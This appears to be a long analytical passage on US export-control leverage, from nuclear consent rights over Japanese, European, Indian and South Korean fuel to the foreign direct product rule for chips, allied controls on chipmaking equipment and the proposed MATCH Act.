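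The two governments extended the arrangement to April 1981. By then Ronald Reagan was president, and he gave priority to relations with Japan (National Security Archive, 2019). Mansfield called the American curbs a "thorn" in Japan's side and wanted to remove them completely, while Senator John Glenn, a sponsor of the 1978 Act, opposed making an exception for Japan. In October 1981 Washington let Tokai operate up to its design capacity while the two sides worked out a long-term arrangement, according to the text in the United Nations Treaty Series.

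Japanese utilities also sent spent fuel to Britain and France for reprocessing and needed US consent for those transfers. In September 1978 a House subcommittee held hearings on pending applications. The hearing record, *Nuclear Fuel Transfer for Reprocessing* (U.S. House of Representatives, 1978), includes analyses concerning the utilities TEPCO and Kansai. According to Milhollin, Washington granted every Japanese request to use plutonium, sometimes in batches to spare Japan inconvenience.

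The United States could use its consent rights to make a shipment safer without refusing it. In the early 1980s, Milhollin told Congress, Japan planned to bring 250 kilograms of plutonium home from France on a freighter with almost no guards. The route passed through the Strait of Malacca, where pirates operated. Washington delayed the voyage until Japanese, American and French warships could escort the freighter.

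In 1988, ten years after the Act ordered renegotiation, the United States gave up most of this power. Its new agreement with Japan contained the consent clauses the Act required, but an accompanying arrangement gave US approval in advance for 30 years. Japan could add a new plant by sending a notice, and the United States could only acknowledge receiving it. The United States could suspend its approval only in extreme circumstances, such as a breach of the NPT. It obtained better plutonium accounting at future plants and stricter security for international air shipments.

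The older agreement did not expire until 2003, so Milhollin thought Washington should keep it. The NRC also opposed the new agreement, warning that 200 to 300 kilograms of plutonium could remain unaccounted for each year. GAO concluded in a 1988 legal opinion that the new agreement did not meet the Act's requirements on consent and timely warning.

Greenberg agrees, arguing that officials cannot compare a risk 30 years ahead with the risk on the day they approve a request, and that a law requiring "prior approval" makes little sense if the agreement has already given it. But the Act did not explicitly forbid advance approval, as GAO acknowledged. It also required officials to speed up their decisions when an agreement already set out the terms for reprocessing, which gave the administration's position some support. Greenberg doubts that a court would now overturn the policy, because judges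 defer to the executive on such matters and Congress let the agreements take effect.

The advance consent has outlasted its original term because neither government asked to renegotiate the agreement in 2018, but either can now end it with six months' notice (The Japan Times, 2018).

### Euratom's seventeen years of waivers

Washington made the same demand of Euratom, whose older agreement did not give the United States the consent rights over reprocessing and retransfer that the Act required. The Act allowed exports to continue for two years if Euratom agreed to negotiate. After that, the president could extend the exemption one year at a time by finding that ending cooperation would seriously harm non-proliferation or security. Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton signed orders extending it every year from 1980 to 1995. Euratom agreed to negotiate but did not accept the new terms,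 and France and Britain ran large commercial reprocessing plants that depended on predictable rules.

Each waiver let American allies refuse without losing US fuel exports. Letting the exemption lapse would have stopped those exports and given business to European and Soviet suppliers. The pressure increased only as the old agreement neared its expiry on 31 December 1995. During the final negotiations, CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, reported that both sides wanted to continue cooperating but still had important differences.

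The United States and Euratom signed a new agreement on 7 November 1995, more than 17 years after the Act. It gave the United States written limits on reprocessing, but immediately approved reprocessing at listed plants in France and Britain with a combined capacity of about 4,700 tonnes a year. The American list of reprocessing plants was empty. As in the Japanese case, Euratom could add plants by notifying the United States, which had to acknowledge the notice within 30 days and could not use the reply to object.

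The president could suspend US consent only with objective evidence of a serious threat to security or a significant increase in the risk of proliferation, comparable to a nuclear test by a non-nuclear member or a breach of the NPT. Disagreement over Europe's choice of fuel cycle was not a permitted reason. Even during a suspension, Euratom could choose to apply the terms of the earlier agreements to an amount of material equal to its old inventory. If the United States suspended consent for a lesser reason, Euratom could end cooperation.

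Washington did secure some lasting controls. Clinton (1995), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, told Congress that safeguards, peaceful-use promises and the American right to approve retransfers to other countries would remain in force if the agreement ended. But according to GAO, the two sides' planned annual accounts would not break down American-origin material by country or facility. The agreement's first 30 years ended in April 2026, and its text provides for further five-year periods unless either side gives six months' notice. The European Commission, in an account published by CORDIS, considered the consent valid in practice for the agreement's whole life.

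### Tarapur's fuel

India had less to offer Washington than Japan or Europe did, and it rejected the 1978 Act's demand for full-scope safeguards, which would cover all its nuclear plants. It accepted safeguards only at the two Tarapur reactors, for which the United States had promised in a 1963 agreement to supply fuel for 30 years. Washington therefore had to choose between keeping that promise and enforcing the new demand.

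In May 1980 the NRC refused to license two shipments. Carter overrode it, arguing among other things that if the United States defaulted, India might be freed from its own promises on safeguards. The House voted to stop the shipments, but the Senate allowed them by 48 votes to 46. They could go ahead because the Act required both chambers to agree to block the president. Congress was unlikely to approve many more exports on these terms.

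In July 1982 Reagan and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi agreed that France would replace the United States as the supplier of fuel for Tarapur. France required safeguards on that fuel but not on India's other facilities. After four years, the United States had obtained no new safeguards, although Tarapur remained open to inspection. The United States and India continued to disagree about whether India needed American consent to reprocess the spent fuel already there.

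French deliveries ended in the early 1990s, after France too had made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. China then provided fuel in 1995 and Russia in 2001. Even the wider agreement among suppliers could delay India's purchases only until a country inside or outside the group was willing to sell.

### South Korea's requests

South Korea has sought rights similar to Japan's, with much less success. In the mid-1970s it arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France while secretly exploring nuclear weapons. Washington pressed both governments to abandon the deal, and Seoul cancelled it in January 1976. The consent right was only part of this pressure, because South Korea also relied on American troops and finance.

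Milhollin estimated that the United States controlled 75 to 80 per cent of the plutonium in South Korea in 1988. The United States discouraged its use, and Milhollin warned that South Korea would expect equal treatment once Japan had received blanket approval. South Korea did ask for advance consent when its 1974 cooperation agreement with the United States was about to expire. The two governments did not settle the question in time, so they extended the old agreement from 2014 to 2016.

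The new agreement with South Korea took effect in November 2015. It gave South Korea advance consent for some research on spent fuel, but not general consent to reprocess it, and set up a joint commission through which South Korea could seek permission to enrich uranium to below 20 per cent. In 2010 Washington had agreed with India on terms for reprocessing American-obligated fuel, although India had nuclear weapons and remained outside the NPT. South Korea, an ally inside the treaty, could reasonably object that it had received less.

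In November 2025, after a summit between President Trump and President Lee Jae-myung, the two governments published a joint fact sheet in which the United States supported a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, subject to their existing agreement and US law. This was a political commitment, and South Korea still needed US consent. The fact sheet also covered tariffs, South Korean investment and nuclear-powered submarines, which suggests that the United States was treating nuclear consent as part of a wider bargain. By then, the United States had kept South Korea from commercial reprocessing for almost 50 years, far longer than it had restrained Japan.

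### A higher standard and a less trusted supplier

Supporters of the Act can point to 1992, when the other suppliers adopted full-scope safeguards as a condition of nuclear supply. The Act had directed the president to seek this standard from all nations, and it kept the United States committed to the standard during the years when the NSG did not meet. American exporters also had a commercial reason to want their competitors to face the same rule.

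The evidence that the Act caused the change is weaker. Most of the original NSG members had already favoured full-scope safeguards in 1975, and the 1978 American law did not change the position of France, the main obstacle. Stewart gives the exposure of Iraq's programme as the main reason the group met again. The Act may have helped make the standard familiar, but the 14-year gap makes it doubtful that American pressure forced other suppliers to follow.

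The consent rights had a clearer effect on some individual decisions. Milhollin told Congress that Washington had used its control over Swiss plutonium to discourage Switzerland from selling South Africa a heavy-water plant. If he was right, consent rights over a supplier's spent fuel gave the United States leverage over that supplier's exports. This leverage weakened when Washington gave consent decades in advance.

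The Act also appears to have damaged trust. It promised to make the United States a reliable supplier, but it changed the terms on which customers had already built reactors. Its drafters recognised the danger, because they required the president to report each year on whether its policies had been counterproductive. In the 1995 agreement, Euratom obtained promises that neither side would use permits to restrict trade or interfere with the other's nuclear programme, and that any suspension would take account of "security and continuity of supply". These clauses suggest that European governments wanted protection against another change in American policy.

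Lost sales are harder to attribute to the Act. In 1988, forecasts cited by Milhollin put the American share of Japan's enrichment needs at only 25 to 50 per cent by 2000. But Japan wanted its own enrichment plant for energy security, and European competitors were already growing for several reasons. India's distrust had a more direct source. Its 2007 agreement with the United States included American support for a fuel reserve to protect its reactors against supply interruptions throughout their working lives.

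## How US law reaches chips and machines made abroad

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS regulates certain products because of the parts inside them or the tools used to make them, even when the seller, the buyer and the factory are all outside the United States. These chip controls do not require an agreement with another government, whereas the United States had a say over Japan's and Euratom's spent fuel because both had signed agreements granting it.

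The Bureau of Industry and Security sets out the rules in the Export Administration Regulations. Under *Part 734*, which covers jurisdiction, an exporter first has to determine whether an item is "subject to" the regulations, and then whether the particular sale needs a licence. A coffee machine built in Ohio remains subject to the regulations anywhere in the world, but its owner can ship it to most countries without a licence.

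### Four tests of jurisdiction

An item comes under US jurisdiction if it meets any of four tests. The simplest is US origin. A Korean factory that bought an etching machine from California ten years ago must check the US rules before reselling it to China, or even to another company in Korea.

The second test, passage through the United States, covers everything on US territory, including goods in a free-trade zone and goods in transit between foreign countries.

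Under the third test, the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product is subject to US export rules if its controlled US content exceeds a set share of its value. Only US parts built into the product and US software shipped with it count toward that share.

The fourth test, the foreign direct product rule, depends on how a product was made, so it can apply to a product with no US content. It can cover a product that is the direct result of certain US technology or software. It can also cover a product from a factory that is the direct result of US technology or software, or that has a "major component" that is. A major component is any equipment essential to making the product, including testing equipment, so one American inspection machine on a production line can be enough to bring the product under the rule.

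Almost every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so the fourth test would cover nearly all advanced chips if it had no other limits. BIS limits it by product type, destination or buyer, and the limits vary between versions of the rule. Most versions also depend on what the exporter knows about where the product is going. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a company cannot protect itself by not asking.

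### The de minimis calculation

The exporter works out the US share of a foreign-made product as follows:

**US share (%) = value of controlled US content ÷ value of the finished item × 100**

| Threshold | When it applies |
|---|---|
| 25% | Most destinations, including China |
| 10% | Countries under the strictest embargoes, such as Iran and North Korea |
| 0% | Specified cases, such as some chipmaking machines that contain a US-origin chip and are going to China |

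A product that exactly meets the 25 or 10 per cent threshold stays outside US jurisdiction under this test.

"Controlled" content means only the US parts that would need a licence if shipped separately to the same destination, so the share varies with the customer's country. Suppose a machine sells for €50 million and contains €4 million of US parts that would need a licence for China. Its controlled US share is 8 per cent for a sale to China. If only €1 million of those parts would need a licence for Japan, the share is 2 per cent for a sale to Japan. Companies disregard the Entity List in this calculation, so a listed buyer doesn't increase the share.

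Both values must reflect fair market prices. A manufacturer cannot lower the share by buying parts cheaply from an American affiliate or by writing down their value in its accounts. It must also assess more sensitive US software separately, even if it comes with the machine. Technology used to design a product doesn't count as content, which is one reason BIS needs the foreign direct product rule to control chips.

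The zero thresholds are exceptions for goods that BIS considers too sensitive for any allowance, including some encryption technology and many military parts. One covers certain lithography machines for advanced chips, but it does not apply if the country that first exports the machine has put it on its own control list. Japan did so in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024. A government can therefore exempt its companies from this zero threshold by adopting a similar control.

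### A Taiwanese chip and a European machine

Suppose a German company designs an AI chip powerful enough to be on the US control list, and TSMC makes it in Taiwan. The chip comes under US jurisdiction as a foreign direct product because TSMC's factory uses American machines that are essential to production. This is true even though the chip is not of US origin, never enters the United States and contains no US parts.

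A sale to China needs a US licence, while a sale to a Japanese company normally does not, subject to conditions. Since January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has required factories to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. A rule that took effect in November 2026 made the presumption harder to overcome. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), factories now need a licence to send certain advanced chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized". A designer headquartered in Germany can qualify as authorized on that basis, but one headquartered in Israel cannot and needs specific approval.

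The Japanese sale would also need a licence if the buyer's parent company were Chinese, or if the chip were going to a data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

Suppose a chipmaking machine built in the Netherlands is one of the advanced types that BIS added to its foreign direct product rule in December 2024. US parts make up 8 per cent of its value, and one of them is a US-origin chip on the control list. For a sale to China, that chip reduces the threshold for US content from the normal 25 per cent to zero, so American rules apply to the machine.

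Replacing the chip with one from Taiwan would avoid the zero threshold but not the foreign direct product rule. That rule puts a listed machine under US jurisdiction if it contains any chip from a factory that uses essential American equipment, even if the machine is worth €50 million and the chip a few euros. Assembly, testing and packaging count as making the chip, so one etched entirely with Japanese machines can still qualify if it was tested on an American one.

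The machine's maker can still sell it to China without a US licence, because the December 2024 rule exempted shipments from a list of allied countries that includes the Netherlands and Japan. The exemption followed negotiations described in the next section. The Dutch government decides whether to allow the export under its own law. If the company shipped the same machine from South Korea or Singapore, which are not on the list, it would need a US licence.

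Neither the zero threshold nor the rule on chipmaking machines applies to a sale to Japan, because both concern China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The ordinary 25 per cent threshold applies instead, and the machine falls below it.

| | AI chip designed in Germany, made in Taiwan | Dutch machine with 8% US content and one US-origin chip |
|---|---|---|
| US origin | No | No |
| Passage through the US | No | No |
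| US content above threshold | No | No, except from a non-exempt country to China |
| Foreign direct product | Yes | Yes for China, no for Japan |
| US licence for China | Needed | Not needed from the Netherlands, needed from a non-exempt country |
| US licence for Japan | Not normally needed | Not needed |

### How the rule grew

The United States introduced the foreign direct product rule in 1959, during the COCOM years, to stop companies from using American technology abroad to make strategic goods for the Soviet bloc. The original design is still in force as the "National Security" version, which covers a product only if it results from sensitive US technology, is on the control list for security reasons, and is going to a country of concern. BIS later wrote similar versions for satellites and less sensitive military goods. The rule caused little controversy for six decades.

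In 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the foreign direct product rule against a single company, Huawei. In May it targeted chips that Huawei had designed and ordered from foreign factories, and in August it extended the rule to other products. BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* traces the current licence requirement to the August rule. The requirement applies if Huawei is the buyer, an intermediary or the end user, or if the product will go into something Huawei makes. Voetelink (2023), in *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law*, notes that the 2020 changes were the first to target a specific business and cover less sensitive goods.

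BIS then adapted the Huawei model for other targets. On 3 February 2022 it gathered the provisions into one section of the regulations (Federal Register 2022). Three weeks later, within a day of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it announced new versions for Russia and Belarus. In February 2023 it added Iran, which was supplying Russia with drones.

The rule of 7 October 2022 applied this approach to China's chip industry. It added advanced AI chips and computers containing them to the control list, and claimed jurisdiction over foreign-made ones going to China. A separate version covered products for Chinese supercomputers. Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* describes a third change, which extended the treatment of Huawei to a group of Chinese organisations working on advanced computing. These organisations are marked "footnote 4" on the Entity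 List, while Huawei and its affiliates are marked "footnote 1".

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) widened the rule on AI chips beyond China to a much larger group of countries. It also covered companies headquartered, or with a parent company, in those countries, wherever they operated, so a Chinese company could no longer avoid the rule by having chips delivered to a subsidiary in Europe. At the same time, BIS published a model certificate that suppliers can sign to warn customers that a foreign-made product may come under one of these rules. The zero threshold for lithography machines dates from the same month.

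In December 2024 BIS created two more versions of the foreign direct product rule, this time for chipmaking machines. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, they took effect on 2 December, with some compliance dates delayed to the end of the month. One version covers listed types of advanced machine going to China and other arms-embargoed countries. The other covers a broader range of equipment, but only if it is for factories making advanced chips in those countries or for companies with a "footnote 5" mark. Both include the single-chip test and have exemptions for shipments from the named allies. The full text is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

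| Version | What it added | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Foreign products of US technology | Strategic goods for countries of concern |
| 2020 | Almost any product made with specified US technology or equipment | Sales involving Huawei |
| October 2022 | AI chips, products for supercomputers, more listed companies | China |
| October 2023 | More countries, and their companies' operations abroad | Listed AI chips and computers |
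| December 2024 | Chipmaking machines that contain a single covered chip | China and similar destinations, with named allies exempt |

These versions remained in force in December 2026, with changes to the one for AI chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had extended licensing of AI chips to the whole world. BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and the rule of 19 November 2026 formally withdrew it. Before the November rule, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters needed licences for about 40 countries, and for companies headquartered in China wherever they were located. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand among the countries added to the licence requirement.

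BIS filed the November rule for public inspection three days before it took effect, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives January 2027 as the deadline for comments. BIS can respond to a new chip or smuggling route much faster than the NSG can change a list, but foreign companies have little time to adapt and their governments have no vote.

### Why foreign companies obey

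A foreign chipmaker's main reason to follow American rules is that it needs American machines, spare parts, design software and technical support. If it breaks the rules, BIS can issue a denial order, which forbids others to supply the company with anything under US jurisdiction. BIS can also put the company on the Entity List.

This threat continues after the company has bought its equipment. Much industrial software stops working unless the user renews a digital key. Under a provision added in December 2024, a supplier needs a licence to send the key whenever it would need one to send the software. If BIS lists a factory that has already bought American software, the supplier needs a licence to send the next key, even though the original sale needed none.

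A listing also puts pressure on foreign suppliers, because a Japanese or European company that sells to a listed organisation without a required licence risks being listed itself. By spring 2026, the Entity List designations that trigger the foreign direct product rule covered more than 150 companies affiliated with Huawei, nearly 100 organisations that Washington associated with Chinese AI, and over a dozen chip factories.

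In September 2025 BIS extended the list to companies in which listed organisations together own at least 50 per cent, so three listed shareholders with 17 per cent each would bring a company under the rule. BIS suspended the change that November as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, so in December 2026 unlisted subsidiaries did not automatically share their owners' status.

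Companies that break these rules also risk fines. In April 2023 BIS fined Seagate $300 million for selling hard drives to Huawei, which was BIS's largest standalone administrative penalty at the time. Most customers could buy the drives without a licence, but Seagate had made them outside the United States with machines that were products of controlled US technology, so the 2020 rule covered their sale to Huawei. Seagate is incorporated in Ireland but runs its business from California, so it could hardly have ignored the penalty. The case is weaker evidence of what BIS could collect from a company with no American property.

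Employees can also be liable. Under the 2018 Act, wilful violations carry fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, and anyone who causes another person to break the rules can be guilty too. American prosecutors need to have a foreign executive in custody before they can try him, but the risk of arrest can make it difficult for him to travel. In March 2024 the Commerce, Treasury and Justice departments reminded people abroad in a joint note that these laws apply to them.

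Losing American inputs is probably the most powerful of these penalties, since it can threaten a chipmaker's whole business because of one customer. A company that makes simpler products, has few American suppliers and earns most of its income in China has much less to lose.

The United States made similar threats over the Siberian pipeline in 1982, and European governments ordered their companies to defy them. Under the US regulations, complying with a foreign law still does not excuse a violation. But governments have rarely created such a conflict over chips. Voetelink observed in 2023 that the recent changes to the foreign direct product rule had met little international criticism. Some allies share US concerns about Chinese military technology, and others may have concluded that protesting would do them too much harm.

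### Does the protective principle justify the rules?

When a Taiwanese company sells a Taiwanese-made chip to a Chinese customer, the United States lacks the two ordinary grounds for jurisdiction, because the company is not acting on US territory and is not a US national. Both grounds were also missing when the European Communities objected to the pipeline sanctions. The United States defends its rules mainly under the protective principle, which lets a state regulate foreigners' conduct abroad that threatens its security. The usual examples of such conduct are espionage, counterfeiting the state's currency and forging its official documents.

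Voetelink argues that the principle can generally justify the foreign direct product rules. International law requires a genuine link between a state and what it regulates, and he thinks US national security can provide one even when the goods contain nothing American. But he says the United States should explain its decisions better if it wants other states to accept them.

His argument is easier to accept for the rule on advanced AI chips than for the Huawei rule. The AI chip rule covers products that BIS has identified as sensitive, so the United States can at least explain what danger it sees in a sale. The Huawei rule can cover products that BIS lets companies sell to most other customers without a licence, such as a hard drive or a household appliance with a few simple chips. Its defenders have to argue that the buyer is dangerous enough to make almost any supply harmful. That may be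 reasonable for a missile manufacturer, but it is harder to defend for every affiliate of a large consumer electronics company.

Even for AI chips, the connection is less direct than in the usual examples. Forging American passports attacks a function of the US government, while selling a chip contributes, at most, to something the buyer may do later. If that is enough to justify jurisdiction, other states can make the same claim about products they consider dangerous, and China has since adopted a similar rule.

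The United States has also weakened its case by using the rules in trade talks. It suspended the ownership rule in return for China's suspension of restrictions on rare earth exports, which makes the rule look less necessary for security. The United States could fairly reply that rare earths go into weapons, so it exchanged one security interest for another. But that doesn't explain why a rule that was essential in September was no longer essential in November.

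In 2019, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel considered the limits of such security claims in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia over transit. It held that states decide for themselves what their essential security interests are, but must do so in good faith and cannot simply relabel trade interests as security. The panel accepted Russia's justification. Under that standard, the narrower US rules would probably survive a challenge, and the Huawei rule might too.

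A company could also argue under US law that Congress never meant to authorise the broadest versions of these rules. The 2018 Act lets the president control items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", and it advises that controls no other country applies should be limited to specific security and foreign policy interests. US courts also have a long-standing practice of reading unclear laws in a way that respects international law. But the Act explicitly covers foreign persons and allows foreign policy aims as well as security ones, so a court could easily side with the government.

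### Why challenges rarely reach court

A foreign government has almost nowhere to challenge these rules. The United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 1985, during a case brought by Nicaragua, so it would have to agree to be sued there. The WTO can still appoint a panel, but Washington has blocked new judges for its appeals body, so a government that loses can keep the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that cannot be heard. In American courts, sovereign immunity protects the US government from a foreign state's claim, and the law that put the WTO agreements into effect bars private lawsuits based on them.

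Companies have somewhat better options. But the 2018 Act exempts most BIS decisions from the law under which American courts normally review agencies, and it lets BIS change its rules without consulting the public first. Companies are mainly left to argue that BIS has plainly exceeded its powers. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected that argument from FedEx in 2022 and compared such claims to a "Hail Mary" pass, a desperate last throw in American football. The same year, the court declined to suspend the listing of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company accused of human rights abuses, and interpreted the government's powers under the Act broadly.

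A foreign court could refuse to recognise the American rule, as the court in The Hague did in the Sensor case. Such a ruling might settle a contract dispute between a European seller and its customer, but it would not stop BIS from cutting off the seller's American supplies. A company that sues BIS in the United States may still need licences from it. Companies can ask a court to review a civil penalty, but Seagate settled instead.

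## How Washington brought other chip suppliers into line

In October 2022 the United States largely stopped its own companies from selling China the machines used to make advanced chips. A Chinese factory that lost its American supplier could still turn to Tokyo Electron or ASML, and an American official told Reuters that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". Washington has since taken much the same approach several times. It adopts its own rule and negotiates privately with other suppliers' governments, which know that it could extend US jurisdiction to their companies. Each government then decides on a national measure.

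### The understanding of January 2023

The United States had already won an important concession by persuasion. During the first Trump administration, ASML was due to ship a Chinese customer one of its most advanced machines, which print chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The machine contained too little American content for Washington to block the sale. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse on X, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte. American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, the export licence lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine. The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019.

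The talks after October 2022 covered a wider range of equipment, including older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The best of these are immersion machines, which hold a film of water between the lens and the silicon wafer to print finer patterns. A factory that exposes each layer several times can use them to make chips that would otherwise need EUV.

In January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding, but they published no text. Japan and the Netherlands announced their plans separately in March. From July, Japan required export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, used in steps from cleaning and deposition to lithography and etching. The Dutch rule took effect in September and covered the most advanced immersion lithography machines and some deposition equipment. Neither list named China. Discretion was useful because China's ambassador to the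 Netherlands had warned that siding with Washington would "not be without consequences".

Kevin Wolf, a former head of US export administration, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that the arrangement had gaps. Unlike the United States, he said, Japan and the Netherlands would not bar their citizens from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. They would also have no equivalent of the Entity List and no special controls on supplies for China's own makers of chipmaking equipment. Dutch and Japanese companies could therefore still sell goods and services that their American competitors could not. Japan's licensing policy was also less strict, at least on paper. American officials generally presumed they would refuse a licence for China, but Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not presume refusal.

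### What allied law permits

*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, by Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, attributes these gaps to both weak laws and weak political will. All the governments they studied could require export licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment without waiting for an international agreement. The Dutch relied on Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security. Japan used a law first passed in 1949. Neither needed new legislation, so a lack of legal power cannot fully explain why they took until mid-2023 to act.

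Their other powers were much narrower than Washington's.

| Kind of control | United States | Allied suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Listed goods | Yes, including rules for China alone | Yes, but generally without rules for one country |
| Named buyers | Entity List | None in the EU outside sanctions law; limited lists in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| Unlisted goods for a particular use | Includes making advanced chips in China | Mostly limited to weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
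| Services by citizens and companies | Includes support for advanced chipmaking in China | Only for weapons of mass destruction |
| Goods made abroad with national technology | Foreign direct product rule | No meaningful equivalent |

South Korea and Taiwan also use laws outside their export control systems to stop companies and engineers from taking chip technology to China. Taiwan has since gone further than the table suggests, adding Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers in June 2025.

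The last row of the table can matter a great deal. In July 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to send South Korea several chemicals used in chipmaking. Japanese companies moved production of the chemicals to their subsidiaries in South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites. This was legal because Japan did not claim control over goods made abroad with Japanese know-how. A Dutch or Japanese control on equipment for China has the same weakness if a company can build the equipment elsewhere.

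### What the delay cost

The American rule took effect about nine months before Japan's and almost eleven months before the Dutch one. China used the time to buy chipmaking equipment. It imported $2.9 billion worth in June and July 2022, before any of these controls. In the same months of 2023 it imported 72 per cent more, $5 billion worth, most of it from the Netherlands and Japan. CSIS quotes these figures, which the *Financial Times* calculated from Chinese customs data.

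The additional $2.1 billion is only a rough measure of the gap's effect. Some of the increase would have happened anyway, because Chinese companies were also expanding production of older chips and could still buy most of the equipment for them. But the figure covers only two months of a much longer gap, and it doesn't measure how useful each machine was for advanced chips.

The machines that the allied lists left out may have mattered more than the months of delay. *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, published by Hindustan Times, reports that China accounted for about 15 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 per cent in 2024, the first full year of the Dutch controls. It also cites an estimate that Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. If that is right, over half of them arrived after the Dutch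 rule took effect. Many make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, but SMIC has used its DUV machines at the limit of their capability to produce Huawei's AI processors.

### Wider jurisdiction and the allies' exemption

The zero threshold of October 2023 brought two older ASML immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i, under American licensing before the Dutch controlled them. When the Netherlands added them to its own control list in September 2024, ASML told shareholders that it would apply to the Dutch government for licences instead of the US government.

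That same summer, US officials reportedly warned Japan and the Netherlands that they might use the foreign direct product rule against Tokyo Electron and ASML if the companies kept supplying China's advanced factories. When BIS extended the rule to chipmaking machines that December, it exempted shipments from both countries, whose own governments had largely blocked sales to those factories.

South Korea and Taiwan did not receive the exemption. The new rules covered chipmaking equipment shipped from South Korea, as well as high-bandwidth memory, a specialised type used with AI processors. Washington left open the possibility of exempting South Korea later if it adopted similar controls. South Korea had more reason than the Netherlands to be careful, because its largest chip companies owned factories in China.

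### Waivers for Korean and Taiwanese plants in China

Samsung and SK Hynix make a large share of their memory chips in China, and TSMC has a plant in Nanjing. These factories all need American tools and parts. Applying the US rules of October 2022 to them in full would have damaged companies from two of the United States' closest partners and disrupted the world's supply of memory, so Washington gave the three companies permission to keep bringing in equipment for one year. A year later it made the permission open-ended, mainly by approving the plants as customers that suppliers could serve without a licence for each shipment.

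In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw this status from the South Korean plants at the end of the year, and it did the same for TSMC's. It said it would license what the factories needed to keep running, but not expansion or better technology. The companies then received annual licences for 2026, which let them keep producing but left them dependent on a decision Washington would make every year. The waivers thus became a means of pressure without any change to the text of the chip controls.

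This kind of leverage is difficult to use fully. If Washington refused a licence, it would first hurt an ally's company, and Chinese memory makers would probably take some of that company's customers. Congress seems to have recognised the problem. Its bill on chipmaking equipment, described below, exempts existing plants in China that non-Chinese companies still own and run. New plants and plants sold to Chinese owners would not be exempt.

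### The dispute over servicing

Engineers from ASML and Tokyo Electron work full-time in their customers' factories, calibrating equipment, replacing worn parts and updating software. American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are not allowed to do this work for advanced Chinese factories. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that the Dutch and Japanese governments still let their companies service installed machines, including models whose sale they would now block. Servicing can bring in as much as a quarter of a toolmaker's income, so the American firms have commercial as well as security grounds to object to this difference.

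ChinaTalk cites some experts who think that China's advanced machines would stop working within a year without foreign support. ChinaTalk itself is more doubtful, with good reason. Most of the engineers who service these machines in China are Chinese, and many work for local subcontractors, so they could carry on if ASML left. Parts would be harder to replace. A DUV machine needs a new laser from time to time, usually from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton. Beijing RSLaser might eventually supply a substitute, and unauthorised dealers already sell copied parts.

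A ban could also give away ASML's technical knowledge. Hindustan Times quotes a pseudonymous lithography specialist who expects the machines to pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company trying to enter the business. It could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and collect their data. Nobody has tested either prediction. The factories would probably lose output at first, and their recovery would depend more on parts than on engineers.

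### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would turn the threat that BIS had used flexibly into a legal obligation with a deadline. As first drafted, the *MATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sets out the following timetable.

| Days after enactment | What officials must do |
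|---|---|
| 0 | Begin talks with the governments of allied suppliers |
| 60 | List the equipment and the Chinese factories that the controls should cover |
| 90 | Brief Congress on which allies have not yet adopted matching controls |
| 150 | Certify that all allies have matched the controls, or name those that have not |
| Up to 240 | Meet the same deadline after a single extension |

To extend the deadline, officials would have to tell Congress that an allied government was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards equivalent controls. They would also have to explain why more time served national security, even though China might use the extra time to stockpile equipment. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the first deadline would fall in late May 2027 and the extended one in late August.

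If an ally missed the deadline, the United States would claim jurisdiction over all the listed equipment exported from that country, either directly or by restricting the American components that the equipment needs. It would refuse licences to send covered equipment anywhere in China, apart from the foreign-owned plants already mentioned, and to service machines in covered factories. The bill defines servicing broadly enough to include remote troubleshooting and training. Once an ally adopted matching rules, Washington could lift its own, but it would have to reimpose them within 60 days if the ally later weakened its rules. The act would expire after five years.

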